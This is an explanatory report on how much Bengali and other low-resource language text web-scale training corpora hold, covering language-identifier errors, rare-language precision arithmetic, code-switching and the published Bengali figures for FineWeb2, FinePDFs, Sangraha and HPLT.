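# How much low-resource language text is hidden in web-scale training corpora

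## How text gets into a training corpus, and what "never shown" can mean

Developers first train a language model to predict the next or a missing piece of text across a very large collection of documents, called the pretraining corpus. Finding out how much of a particular language the corpus contains is harder than it sounds, and the best-known dispute about this concerns Bengali. In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language Google had supposedly not trained it on. Within days, BuzzFeed News pointed out that Google's own paper on the model, PaLM, put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data.

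Figures like 0.026% are by-products of a chain of automatic steps, any of which can lose or misfile text. Whether that figure is right, and whether it settles the matter, depends on those steps.

### From the web to a corpus

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit of the same name has kept since 2007. Common Crawl counts over 300 billion pages in the archive. The February 2026 crawl alone contained 2.1 billion pages and 363 tebibytes of uncompressed content (Vaughan, 2026, *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs*). Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

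Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) turned 96 of these crawls into *FineWeb2*, a 20-terabyte corpus, and describe the process in unusual detail. Their procedure is a fair guide to how others work. They removed addresses on a blocklist of adult sites and extracted the readable text from each page's HTML, the markup that governs its layout.

Next, a program called a language identifier assigns a language label to each document, line or word, usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1. For an earlier, English-only corpus, the team had kept every document that scored at least 0.65 for English, which was about 40% of the total. The other 60% went to a second identifier, GlotLID, which has labels for 1,880 languages and assigns one main language to each document. If an identifier has no label for a language, text in that language is either left out or labeled as another language.

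A label alone does not get a document into the corpus, because builders also set a confidence threshold. Older corpora used one cutoff for every language, 0.7 in mC4 and 0.5 in CC-100. Penedo and colleagues computed one per language:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median(X) − σ(X)}}

Here X stands for the scores of all documents under that label and σ for their standard deviation. The cutoff is the median score minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. The rule came from ablation, an experiment that removes one component or step and retrains the model to see what changes. For Swahili the best cutoff was around 0.3, and even that lenient value removed almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili. Some of the discarded text was presumably real Swahili that was short, noisy or mixed with something else.

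Deduplication groups near-identical documents and keeps one from each group. This team did it before filtering, though most builders do it last. Quality filters drop documents that do not look like ordinary prose, such as those that are too repetitive or contain fewer than two of the language's most common words. The team based several filter settings on each language's Wikipedia, which probably makes the filters more likely to drop informal writing.

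The last step is mixing, in which builders decide how much weight to give each part of the corpus in training. Penedo and colleagues repeated some documents up to ten times, favouring groups of duplicates that had survived the filters well. Model makers then add other sources. PaLM's corpus had 780 billion tokens, the words or parts of words in which a model reads text. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, break it down as 50% social media conversations, 27% filtered web pages, 13% books, 5% source code, 4% Wikipedia and 1% news. They describe the books and the news only as "presumably English".

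### One page, one label

A hypothetical recipe page, posted by a cook in Dhaka on an American blogging platform, contains 1,000 words. The menu, sidebar, cookie notice and list of related articles make up 650 of them, all in English. Readers' comments add 200 words in Bengali script and 50 words of Bengali typed in Latin letters. The cook's introduction is a 50-word Bengali paragraph followed by a 50-word English translation.

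An identifier that gives one label per document will most likely choose English. If the score is 0.7, the page passes the English cutoff and joins the English corpus. Its 300 Bengali words add nothing to the Bengali count, but a model will still train on them. If the extraction step removes the menu and sidebar, 50 English words remain beside the 300 Bengali ones. The label then probably changes to Bengali, and the English translation is counted as Bengali. If the extractor also removes the comments, 50 words of each language remain, and the label could be either. Whichever label the page gets, the statistics won't show that it contains a translation.

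The percentages in Common Crawl's language tables also count only the first language reported for each page, although the identifier behind them can report up to three (Common Crawl, 2024). English boilerplate is common on pages in other languages. When volunteers labelled web text by language for *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), many documents in other languages contained so many English lines that the team used a filter to remove those lines. Volunteers had labelled "Post a Comment" as Indonesian, Malayalam, Vietnamese and Swahili, as well as English.

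Finding pages like the cook's means looking below the level of the page. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this for 240 billion tokens of English, German, Spanish and French web text. They were after bilingual documents, meaning documents with substantial passages in two languages, whether or not the passages translate each other. An identifier scored every sentence for both languages. Weighting the scores by sentence length gave each document a share p for one language and 1 − p for the other, and from these they computed the entropy:

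H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is zero for a page in one language and highest for an even split. With natural logarithms, the recipe page, which is 70% English, scores about 0.61. The cutoff was 0.1, which a page reaches when roughly 2% of it is in the second language. About 5% of the corpus met it, and a large language model that checked these candidates confirmed about 2% of the corpus, or nearly five billion tokens, as bilingual. But all four languages have plenty of text online, so the rate for pages that mix English and Bengali could be quite different.

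### How text goes uncounted

The simplest way text gets hidden is by being labelled as the wrong language. This lowers the count for its real language and raises the count for the other, so researchers use several measures to evaluate a language identifier. Precision is the share of text labelled as a language that really is in that language. Recall is the share of text in a language that the identifier labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of text in other languages that wrongly receives the label. A published total can therefore include a lot of text in other languages (low precision) and still miss much of the text in the language itself (low recall).

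Text also leaks past filters meant to keep only English. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) estimated that corpora generally taken to be English each held between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages, less than 1% of the text. Leaked text here means text in a language that the corpus builders meant to leave out or did not know was there.

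Code-switching, the alternation between languages within one conversation, document or sentence, is harder to count because researchers define it differently, which explains much of the gap between two estimates. Shao and colleagues classified 72% of their bilingual documents as code-switching, from Pinterest pages to Amazon reviews, but they included articles that merely quote a foreign phrase. Briakou and colleagues read 100 English-French passages from PaLM's corpus and classified only 10% as code-switching, because they reserved the term for speakers who alternate within a conversation. They had separate classes for foreign names and citations (21%) and for unrelated text that happened to share a page (24%).

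In Bengali, code-switching often occurs alongside romanisation, the use of Latin letters for a language normally written in another script. Social media users mix Bengali with English so often that the blend has a name, Banglish, and *BanglishDepYT* (2026) notes that it causes problems for software designed for one language at a time. Language identifiers such as GlotLID use a separate label for each pairing of language and script. An identifier without a label for Bengali in Latin letters cannot label "ami bhalo achi" ("I am well") correctly. Phonetic spellings also vary from writer to writer.

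Parallel text, a passage together with its translation, made up 14% of the bilingual documents that Shao and colleagues found. Much of it came from doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries and travel listings. More parallel text probably sits in separate documents. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* estimates that 15% of websites, and a third of the million most visited, exist in more than one language. When each version has its own address, they enter the corpus as unrelated pages, and a search for pages that mix languages misses them.

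Human-language text in source code is easy to overlook. Programmers write comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, and many write them in their own language. Collections of code are usually sorted by programming language, with no record of the human language used in the comments. Code made up 5% of PaLM's corpus, or 39 billion tokens. If one in a thousand of those tokens were in non-English comments, that would be 39 million tokens.

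### Why Bengali counts as low-resource

A low-resource language has little usable digital text, however many people speak it. Bengali has about 285 million speakers, including second-language speakers, and a literary history of more than a thousand years. But *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) collects figures showing that it supplies less than 0.5% of web content, compared with 49.5% for English. The paper places Bengali in the middle of a well-known ranking of languages by available data and research attention.

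Corpus counts bear this out, especially when measured in words. FineWeb2 has 87 gigabytes of Bengali and 85 of Slovak, although Slovak has only perhaps five million native speakers. These sizes overstate the amount of Bengali text relative to Slovak, because a Bengali character takes three bytes to store while most Latin letters take one. In words, the corpus has 6.2 billion for Bengali and 14.8 billion for Slovak.

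A percentage of tokens is a similarly poor measure of how much text a language has, unless one knows which model's vocabulary was used to count them. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) measured how many tokens common models need for a word. An English word takes about 1.3. A Bengali word takes 7.9 with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 and 4.0 with that of a recent Mistral model, because vocabularies built mostly from Latin-script text split Bengali into fragments, often smaller than a single character. A billion tokens is therefore about 770 million words of English, but only 250 million or 127 million words of Bengali, depending on the model.

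Not everyone accepts that Bengali is a low-resource language. Bhowmik and colleagues point to about 30 billion tokens of curated Bengali in one collection of Indian-language text and argue that Bengali lacks good tests more than it lacks data. Roy and Roy compare the same 30 billion with two trillion English tokens and describe a 67-to-1 deficit. They concede that the two counts come from different corpora, so the ratio gives an order of magnitude at most. The two positions are compatible, because 30 billion tokens is plenty for a small dedicated model but very little compared with what English has.

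### Three meanings of "never shown"

The strongest version of the claim, which the *60 Minutes* wording suggested, is that the corpus contained no text in the language at all. Supporting it would require searching the whole corpus line by line, including code and "English" sources, with a language identifier whose recall for that language is known. A label count of zero is not enough, because a share of one part in 100,000 would still have given PaLM 7.8 million tokens. A simpler check for Bengali is to count its letters, which have their own block in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Assamese shares the block, so the count is an upper limit for Bengali in its own script, and it misses romanised Bengali. If a thorough search found nothing and the model could still use the language, the likeliest explanation would be cross-lingual transfer, the use in one language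 of what a model learned from text in another, perhaps a close relative.

A more modest claim is that the corpus may have held text in the language but had no translations or worked examples of the task. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said of PaLM that it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". To test for such pairs, Briakou and colleagues split each bilingual passage into sentences, converted every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept pairs across the two languages whose numbers were close. The method misses translations shorter than a sentence, such as a word with its gloss in brackets, so it gives a minimum. Testing a claim about answering questions would require a comparable search for quizzes, exam papers and help pages, and a check of any training after pretraining. High scores on BLEU and chrF can't test these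 claims, because they measure how closely a translation matches a reference by word or character sequences, on a scale from 0 to 100, and not where the model learned to translate.

The term "zero-shot" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean that the prompt contains no examples of the task, which anyone can check by reading the prompt. It can also mean that a language or task was supposedly absent from training, and checking that takes the searches just described. Blevins and Zettlemoyer object to the second meaning when it is applied to English models used in other languages, because text in those languages had leaked into the models' training data.

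Sometimes "never shown" means only that nobody deliberately added the text to the corpus. Briakou and colleagues call the bilingual part of such text "incidental bilingualism". Evidence for this kind of claim comes from the builders' records of which sources they chose, what they set their filters to remove, and whether they added any translation data. Searching the corpus can't establish what they intended. The claim can therefore be true of a corpus that contains millions of translated sentences, and a model learns from a stray translation on a recipe page just as it would from one an engineer had selected.

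## How often language identifiers are wrong, and why rare languages suffer most

Almost every published figure for the amount of Bengali, Assamese or Yoruba in a corpus comes from counting the labels a language identifier assigned. The best identifiers are right more than 90% of the time on standard tests, but on the open web the same kind of program has produced "corpora" of rare languages that were mostly English, Russian or broken PDF files. This difference is partly due to how identifiers work and partly due to how unevenly the web's text is spread across languages.

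### How an identifier assigns a label

Language identifiers for web text mostly rely on short sequences of characters, without analyzing grammar or meaning. Many current identifiers use fastText, an open-source text classifier. Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) used it to build GlotLID, the identifier that later sorted FineWeb2 by language.

GlotLID breaks a line of text into its words and into every sequence of two to five characters. Each frequent word and each sequence has a list of 256 numbers, which training has adjusted. The program averages these lists into a single list, x, so word order no longer matters. A linear classifier then multiplies the numbers in x by a set of weights for each language, w, and adds up the products. The last step turns these sums into scores between 0 and 1:

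score for language l = exp(w_l · x) / Σ_k exp(w_k · x)

The denominator sums over all the languages, so the scores add up to 1. The language with the highest score becomes the label, and that score is the confidence that corpus builders compare with their threshold.

The training text was 289 million sentences in 1,832 languages, from sources such as Wikipedia, Bible translations, storybooks and news sites. Kargaran and colleagues drew sentences from each language in proportion to its share of this text raised to the power 0.3, so a language with 10,000 times as many sentences as another was sampled only about 16 times as often. Without this kind of correction, the model would hardly learn the small languages. But the correction also makes rare languages far more common in training than on the web, so the model probably assigns their labels too often.

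Two older programs from Google work differently. CLD2, from 2013, uses naive Bayes, which multiplies the probabilities of the pieces of text under each language as if the pieces were independent. CLD3 is a nonlinear classifier that feeds sequences of one to three characters into a small neural network. According to Penedo and colleagues, mC4 relied on CLD3, CC-100 and CulturaX on a 176-language fastText model, and the second release of the HPLT corpora on OpenLID, another fastText model.

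Builders keep using such simple programs because they are fast. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues timed most of the common identifiers on one computer. CLD2 labelled about 43,700 sentences per second, GlotLID about 3,100, and AfroLID 66. AfroLID uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and would run faster on graphics chips. At the measured speeds, five billion sentences would take GlotLID 19 days and AfroLID almost two and a half years.

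### The arithmetic of rare languages

Suppose that a crawl has N documents and that a share p of them are in the language of interest. If the identifier's recall is r, it correctly labels r·p·N documents. The other (1 − p)·N documents are in other languages, and at a false positive rate of f it wrongly gives the label to f·(1 − p)·N of them. Dividing the correct labels by all the labels gives the precision:

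precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

N cancels out, so a larger crawl doesn't help.

If a language accounts for 1 document in 100,000, ten million documents include 100 in that language. An identifier with 95% recall finds 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also mislabels about 10,000 documents from other languages, so its precision is about 1%. Lowering the rate to 0.006% reduces the wrong documents to 600, but precision is still only about 14%. Finding all 100 documents instead of 95 would barely raise that figure. For half of the corpus to be in the right language, the false positive rate would have to be below 1 in 100,000.

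When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues pooled six test sets, GlotLID's false positive rate averaged 0.1% across 76 languages and 0.006% across 1,351. The second rate is lower mostly because a mislabeled line is a false positive for only one label, so the average per label falls as the number of labels grows. Multiplying each rate by the number of other labels gives an overall error of about 8% of lines in both cases.

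An average also doesn't show where the errors come from, which matters much more when a related language is far more common. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, shares a script with Tibetan. In a test with about 1,000 sentences per language, GlotLID labelled 103 Tibetan sentences as Dzongkha, and 91% of the resulting Dzongkha corpus was correct. Kargaran and colleagues then made Tibetan 100 times as common in the test to imitate the imbalance of the web. The same identifier now labelled 10,300 Tibetan sentences as Dzongkha, and only 9% of the corpus was correct.

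A stricter confidence threshold lowers the false positive rate, but seldom by enough to make labels for rare languages reliable. On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a threshold of 0.5 cut GlotLID's average false positive rate from 0.14% to 0.06%. For a language that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the texts in a corpus, precision would still be under 2%.

For English, the same formula gives high precision, even at an error rate that ruins a rare-language corpus. If English makes up 40% of documents, roughly the share that passed the filter for Penedo and colleagues' English corpus, a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% give a precision of 99.8%. But English corpora are so large that the remaining 0.2% is still a lot of text. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, it comes to 20 billion tokens of other languages. If Bengali were only 1% of that, the "English" corpus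 would hold 200 million Bengali tokens that are missing from counts of Bengali text.

### Google's crawl for a thousand languages

Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), a Google team that wanted to collect web text in 1,000 languages, gave the first full statement of this problem in *Language ID in the Wild*. They began with a CLD3-type identifier trained on equal amounts of text per language. A version for 1,629 languages reached a median F1 of 97.9 on test sentences. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, 2PR/(P + R), here on a scale from 0 to 100.

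A trial crawl gave very noisy results, so the team ran a crawl for 224 languages on about 100 billion documents to study the errors. They labelled every sentence by language, took the most common label as the document's language, and kept only the sentences with that label. This should have removed many errors. Annotators who spoke the languages, or closely related ones, then read samples labelled as 17 of the languages. For the median language, only 5.5% of the sentences were labelled correctly.

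Some errors arose because different languages happened to share character sequences. Half of the sentences labelled Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, were English sentences containing "essay" at least three times, because "essa" is among the most frequent four-letter sequences in Oromo. Drawn-out words like "lyyyin" caused similar errors, because each repetition of a sequence raises the score of whichever language it is common in. Garbled PDF text made up about 91% of the Varhadi corpus. The Cherokee corpus contained English written in Cherokee characters that resemble Latin letters.

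Language identifiers can misidentify Bengali when people put a space between all the letters of a word for effect, because the spaces break up the letter sequences that identifiers depend on. Such text made up 58% of what the crawl had collected as Santali in Bengali script, and most of that "Santali" was Bengali. Any count of Bengali text would have missed it, though the amount may have been trivial next to all the Bengali online.

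The identifier also mislabelled text in languages or scripts it had not been trained on. It had learned Kazakh and Kyrgyz only in Cyrillic, so it labelled both as Uyghur when they appeared in Arabic script, and they made up most of the Uyghur corpus. Caswell and colleagues call such languages "out-of-model cousins". Adding more languages to an identifier reduces this kind of error, which is one reason GlotLID covers so many.

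The team tried three remedies. The simplest kept a sentence only if at least 20% of its words appeared in a word list for the language, which raised median precision to 52.5%. This filter does little for Nigerian Pidgin, which shares most of its vocabulary with English, so the second remedy required at least one word that is common in the language and rare on the rest of the internet, such as "wetin", Pidgin for "what". Its median precision was 47.5%. Penedo and colleagues later adopted a similar filter for FineWeb2. The third remedy was a transformer trained on both the noisy crawl and labelled sentences, and its median precision was 71.2%.

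No remedy worked best for every language. For Oromo, filtering by distinctive words raised precision from 5% to 80%, while the transformer raised it to 33%. The filter also removed 99% of the collected text. For Bhojpuri, a relative of Hindi, precision stayed at 4% with the word filter but rose to 83% with the transformer. For Guinea-Bissau Creole, which resembles Portuguese, the annotators found no correct sentences with any method.

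### A test made from web pages

Caswell and colleagues noted that no large test set of real web text existed, and for years afterwards researchers kept comparing identifiers on clean sentences. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues published CommonLID in January 2026 to fill this gap. It contains 373,230 lines of web text in 109 language varieties, averaging 216 characters per line. More than 80 annotators, mostly native speakers from the language-technology community, marked the passages on each page that were in their language.

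Only 12.9% of the lines had more than one annotator. Labels conflicted on 3.2% of those lines, or 2.3% excluding mislabelled English boilerplate, and more than half of the conflicts involved varieties of Arabic. The labels on those lines are therefore fairly dependable, but most lines were judged by only one person.

The table compares the eight identifiers on CommonLID and FLORES+, a standard test of about 1,000 sentences that professionals translated into more than 200 languages. Each figure is an average over the languages the identifier covers, with every language weighted equally.

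| Identifier | Method | CommonLID varieties covered | F1 on FLORES+ | F1 on CommonLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | Naive Bayes | 68 | 87.8 | 79.3 |
| fastText (Meta's 218-language model) | fastText | 74 | 92.2 | 72.6 |
| GlotLID | fastText | 96 | 96.5 | 68.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | fastText | 76 | 90.4 | 68.0 |
| CLD3 | Neural network | 55 | 71.5 | 66.2 |
| Franc | Three-character sequences | 70 | 80.4 | 61.3 |
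| FUN-LangID | Common character strings | 86 | 86.2 | 57.8 |
| AfroLID | Transformer | 23 | 67.9 | 43.5 |

GlotLID's score falls from 96.5 to 68.6. CLD2, a much older identifier trained on web pages, scores highest on the languages it covers, but its task is easier because it leaves out many of the rarer ones. If each identifier gets zero for the languages it doesn't cover, GlotLID leads 60.4 to 49.5.

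Many of GlotLID's errors involve the short pieces of text around articles. It labelled the line "Tags: Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F." as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a reference to a blog post about pronunciation as Manx. Lines like these are common on web pages, and Manx has so little text online that mislabelling even a tiny fraction of them as Manx would be enough to outnumber the genuine Manx lines.

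Still, the fall to 68.6 overstates how much worse GlotLID does on web text. The two averages cover different languages, and several CommonLID labels overlap. For example, a line that annotators marked as both Arabic and Egyptian Arabic appears in the test twice, and an identifier that gives one label can match only one copy. *AFROSCOPE* (Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2026) tested GlotLID on CommonLID lines in 25 African languages and found an F1 of 94.3. About 7% of the test sentences overlapped with GlotLID's training data. That may have raised the score, but it can hardly explain a difference of more than 25 points. The choice of languages and labels seems to matter as much as the move to web text.

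CommonLID also has a selection bias, which the paper acknowledges. Pages in languages such as Oromo or Breton are too rare for annotators to find by reading random web pages, so existing tools had to find them first. For each language, the team took up to 1,000 documents per identifier from each of two crawls, using fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID. They added documents from MADLAD-400, a corpus that another identifier had already sorted. A page that all of these tools missed could not be in the test. CommonLID can therefore show how often identifiers' labels differ from annotators' on text that some tool has already recognised, but not how much text all the tools miss, which matters more for finding hidden text.

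The bias probably makes false positives look rarer as well. The annotators marked text in languages they knew, so a page of garbled characters wrongly labelled as Banjar would have gone unmarked. The team had also filtered out short and noisy documents beforehand, and a raw crawl has plenty of both.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that large language models were much less accurate than GlotLID outside the most widely covered languages. They gave four OpenAI models about 15,000 lines from the pooled test sets, with no examples in the prompt. The best model, GPT-5, scored 91.8 on the 76 widely covered languages, against 93.5 for GlotLID. It scored 66.6 against 90.6 on African languages, and 70.3 against 90.0 on the full list of 1,351 languages. More recent models may have closed some of that gap, but running one over billions of pages would still cost far more than running GlotLID.

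Language identifiers do poorly outside the standard tests partly because their training text for many rare languages is almost entirely religious. Kwon and colleagues found that Bible text made up 73% of the African-language sentences in GlotLID's training data and 95% of those in AfroLID's. An identifier trained this way may partly learn to recognise scripture. In *ConLID*, Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with contrastive training, which pulls the numerical representations of texts in the same language together and pushes those of different languages apart, whatever the subject. For low-resource languages, performance on unfamiliar kinds of text improved by 3.2 percentage points, a useful gain but a small one compared with the false positive problem.

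### Close relatives and shared scripts

Bengali and Assamese share a script and much of their vocabulary. Assamese has its own letters for the sounds "r" and "w", which can help an identifier distinguish the two languages, but a short line may contain neither letter. CommonLID has 1,886 Bengali lines but only 213 Assamese ones.

Confusion between Bengali and Assamese would affect the Assamese corpus much more. If the web had 50 times as much Bengali as Assamese and an identifier labelled 1% of the Bengali as Assamese, the Bengali corpus would lose only 1% of its text. But if the identifier correctly labelled 95% of the Assamese, about a third of the resulting Assamese corpus would be Bengali.

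Czech and Slovak are also close enough for their speakers to understand each other, but the amounts of text are much less lopsided. If there were twice as much Czech as Slovak, the same 1% error would make the Slovak corpus about 2% Czech. Letters help here too, because Czech has ě, ř and ů, while Slovak has ľ, ĺ and ŕ, but these clues disappear when people type without accents. CommonLID has 933 lines of Czech and none of Slovak, so it can't show how often identifiers mix them up.

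*OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem more closely for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. It revises the identifier behind HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual web corpus. The previous version could identify Serbian only in Cyrillic script, although many Serbs write in Latin script. Readers who inspected the corpus's Bosnian section found that half of it was Serbian in Latin script. The new version has labels for Latin-script Serbian and for text that is not language.

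The extra label helped but did not solve the problem. In a test on 2,600 sentences from parliamentary debates, 153 of them from Bosnia, the new version correctly identified 48% of the Bosnian sentences, but only 12% of the sentences it labelled Bosnian were Bosnian. It identified 54% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script, compared with 32% for GlotLID. About a fifth of the errors in a sample were in passages that contained nothing to distinguish the languages, so the labels for such passages, and any counts that include them, are close to arbitrary.

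None of this shows up in broad averages. The same identifier had an F1 of 99.8 on a set of cleaned web documents in 23 languages. Standard test sets can even be mislabelled. The identifier's previous version had labelled 31% of the "Occitan" samples in a collection of human rights translations as Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy. But four of the seven "Occitan" translations were actually in Francoprovençal, a language the identifier had no label for.

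Fedorova and colleagues got the fewest false positives by running two identifiers and keeping only the text on which OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed. This method, which HPLT 4.0 uses, also discards more text that was correctly labelled. In the parliamentary test, precision for Latin-script Serbian rose from 95% to 98%, while recall fell from 54% to 29%. On a set of Twitter users writing in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, the two identifiers never agreed, so the method would have discarded everything. A cleaner corpus can therefore give a worse estimate of how much text exists. The team also lists Bengali among the languages for which HPLT 3.0 had very little text relative to the number of speakers, and added Bengali training data in response. The shortage could mean that the old identifier was missing Bengali or that the crawl contained little of it.

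Kwon and colleagues' system for African languages covers 640 languages and works in two stages. A general model first proposes a label. If that label belongs to a group of languages that are often confused, a second model trained on such groups makes the final decision. The second stage raised F1 on the confusable languages by 1.57 points. On their own test, the best version scored 97.9 and GlotLID scored 71.9, but GlotLID has no label for many of the languages tested. On the African part of CommonLID, the scores were much closer, with 96.7 for the new system and 94.3 for GlotLID. The new system's average false positive rate there was 0.04%, slightly higher than GlotLID's 0.03%. For a language that makes up 1 in 100,000 documents, those rates mean a precision of about 2% for the new system and 3% for GlotLID.

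### Two languages in one sentence

All of these tests allow only one correct label per line. *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether identifiers could name every language in a sentence, counting an answer as correct only if it had all the right labels and no others. OpenLID, one of the three systems tested, scored 93% on single-language sentences. It scored 2% on 376 Turkish–English sentences from Twitter and a Turkish forum, almost all of which mixed the two languages. The best system scored 7% on the same sentences.

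The usual error was to miss the second language. OpenLID recognised Turkish in 95% of the sentences that contained it and English in only 3%. For Indonesian and English the figures were 73% and 7%. This happened because the scores must add up to 1, so a high score for Turkish leaves little for English, and Burchell and colleagues accepted only labels that scored above 0.3. No label scored high enough in 12% of the mixed Spanish–English sentences, so a corpus builder using these settings would have lost them.

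The team also built an identifier, MultiLID, that scores each language separately. It recognised English in 21% of the Turkish–English sentences, but its recall for Turkish fell to 73%. It predicted 54 different languages across this set, which contains only two. It labelled one post with drawn-out spellings, ending in "cool kids of bursaaaaa", as a mixture of Latgalian, a language of Latvia, and Wolof, a language of Senegal.

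Programs built for one known pair of languages do much better. *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching* (2016) reported accuracies around 95% for such programs, which label each word separately. But in a web crawl, the pair of languages to expect on each page isn't known in advance. People are not always sure which language a word belongs to either. In one annotation effort, almost 7% of the distinct words received labels in more than one language. Annotators of a Turkish–German collection could not agree on whether "leggings" was still English or had become German.

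Burchell and colleagues could not include Hindi–English or Nepali–English, two of the standard tests for mixed-language text, because the Hindi and Nepali words in them are written in Latin letters and OpenLID's training data has no Indian languages in Latin letters. Romanised Bengali has the same problem.

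## How much Bengali the main corpora report

The builders of open corpora usually publish how much text they collected in each language. For Bengali, the amounts range from 470 million words to 30 billion tokens. Much of the difference comes from builders including different kinds of text and counting in different units.

Some published figures count websites or pages rather than amounts of text. W3Techs' *Usage of Bengali as content language broken down by web panels* (2026) puts Bengali at less than 0.1% of websites whose language is known. A newspaper with a million Bengali articles and a shop with one Bengali page each count as one website. Common Crawl publishes percentages of pages, so the newspaper counts a million times as much as the shop, but a 50-word notice still counts as much as a 5,000-word essay. Its percentages also cover only HTML pages, not PDFs.

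### The published figures

Four collections have published figures for their Bengali text. Hugging Face built FineWeb2 from web pages and used similar methods to build FinePDFs, released in 2025, from the PDFs in Common Crawl. Sangraha, listed on the Indian government's AI dataset platform, AIKosh, combines Indian-language text from human-verified websites, scanned PDFs, transcripts, older corpora and machine translations. Sketch Engine's *bnTenTen* is a smaller web corpus made for studying Bengali.

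The table also includes three smaller languages for comparison. Sinhala is spoken in Sri Lanka, and Assamese and Manipuri are spoken in north-east India. The Manipuri figure covers only text in Bengali script and comes from *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), the paper on HPLT 2.0.

| Language | Corpus | Source of the text | Published amount | How the builders recognised the language |
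|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | FineWeb2 | Web pages, 2013 to April 2024 | 6.15 billion words, 15.2 million documents, 87.0 GB | GlotLID, once per document |
| Bengali | FinePDFs | PDFs, 2013 to February 2025 | 8.01 billion tokens, 539,000 documents, 4.04 GB | GlotLID, averaged over pages |
| Bengali | Sangraha | Websites, PDFs, transcripts, older corpora, translations | 30.0 billion tokens | Partly by human checks of websites |
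| Bengali | bnTenTen | Web pages, March and April 2021 | 470 million words | Samples from the largest sites checked by hand |
| Sinhala | FineWeb2 | As above | 512 million words, 1.19 million documents, 7.05 GB | As above |
| Assamese | Sangraha | As above | 12.0 billion tokens | As above |
| Manipuri in Bengali script | HPLT 2.0 | Web pages | 1.63 million words, 2,934 documents | OpenLID |

FineWeb2 has the most useful figure for web pages, because Penedo and colleagues report words, documents and bytes and describe the steps that produced them. Bengali is the 29th-largest language by bytes in the corpus, which excludes English. The corpus contains about 22 words of Bengali for each of the language's 285 million speakers, compared with more than 25 words per speaker for Sinhala, which has fewer than 20 million speakers, mostly in Sri Lanka.

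Sangraha's total of 30 billion Bengali tokens matches the figure that Bhowmik and colleagues cited as curated Bengali text, but AIKosh lists only 10.6 billion of them as verified. Another 5.6 billion come from existing multilingual corpora, filtered by comparison with the verified text. The remaining 13.8 billion, or 46%, are synthetic. The builders machine-translated English Wikimedia pages and then converted the translations to Latin letters. If the count includes both versions, it contains the same articles twice.

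Synthetic text makes up 97% of Sangraha's Assamese. Sangraha has 2.5 times as much Bengali as Assamese in total, but 36 times as much in the verified part.

The newest HPLT release is much larger than FineWeb2. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, taken from 57 Common Crawl snapshots and older Internet Archive crawls. Its main size comparison covers only European languages, but it also describes the make-up of the Bengali part. About 77% of the Bengali documents are narrative, a category that consists largely of news reports in most languages. Only 63% of the Bengali segments (roughly lines or sentences) are unique, perhaps because news sites repeat headlines and menus on every page. That share was 56% in the previous release, before the team began removing near-duplicates across crawls, while the average over all languages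 rose from 52% to 73%.

### Documents, bytes and words

Both Hugging Face corpora report documents and gigabytes, but comparing them on either measure gives little indication of their relative amounts of Bengali text. FineWeb2 has 28 times as many Bengali documents as FinePDFs and more than 21 times as many gigabytes.

The 87 gigabytes of Bengali in FineWeb2 come to 14 bytes per word, which is about right for uncompressed text because each Bengali character takes three bytes. FinePDFs has 4.04 gigabytes for 8.01 billion tokens, or half a byte per token. A token normally takes up at least one byte, so the 4.04 gigabytes must be the size of compressed files.

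Bengali documents average 405 words in FineWeb2 and about 14,900 tokens in FinePDFs. The FinePDFs average is perhaps 1,900 words if Hugging Face counted tokens with Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer, which it used in its own experiments. At that rate, FinePDFs would contain around a billion words of Bengali, about a sixth as many as FineWeb2.

Word counts also depend on how a corpus splits text into words. HPLT 2.0 uses `wc`, a standard Unix tool that treats anything between two spaces as a word. FineWeb2 uses separate word-splitting software for different languages, because many scripts, especially in Southeast Asia, do not put spaces between words. For Dutch the two methods give similar results, at 515 words per document in HPLT 2.0 and 507 in FineWeb2. For Burmese they give 331 and 548. Some of that gap could come from differences in document length. But Nepali, which does put spaces between words,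 has more words per document in HPLT 2.0 than in FineWeb2, so the low Burmese figure probably reflects the way `wc` counts. Bengali also uses spaces, so its word counts should be fairly safe from this problem.

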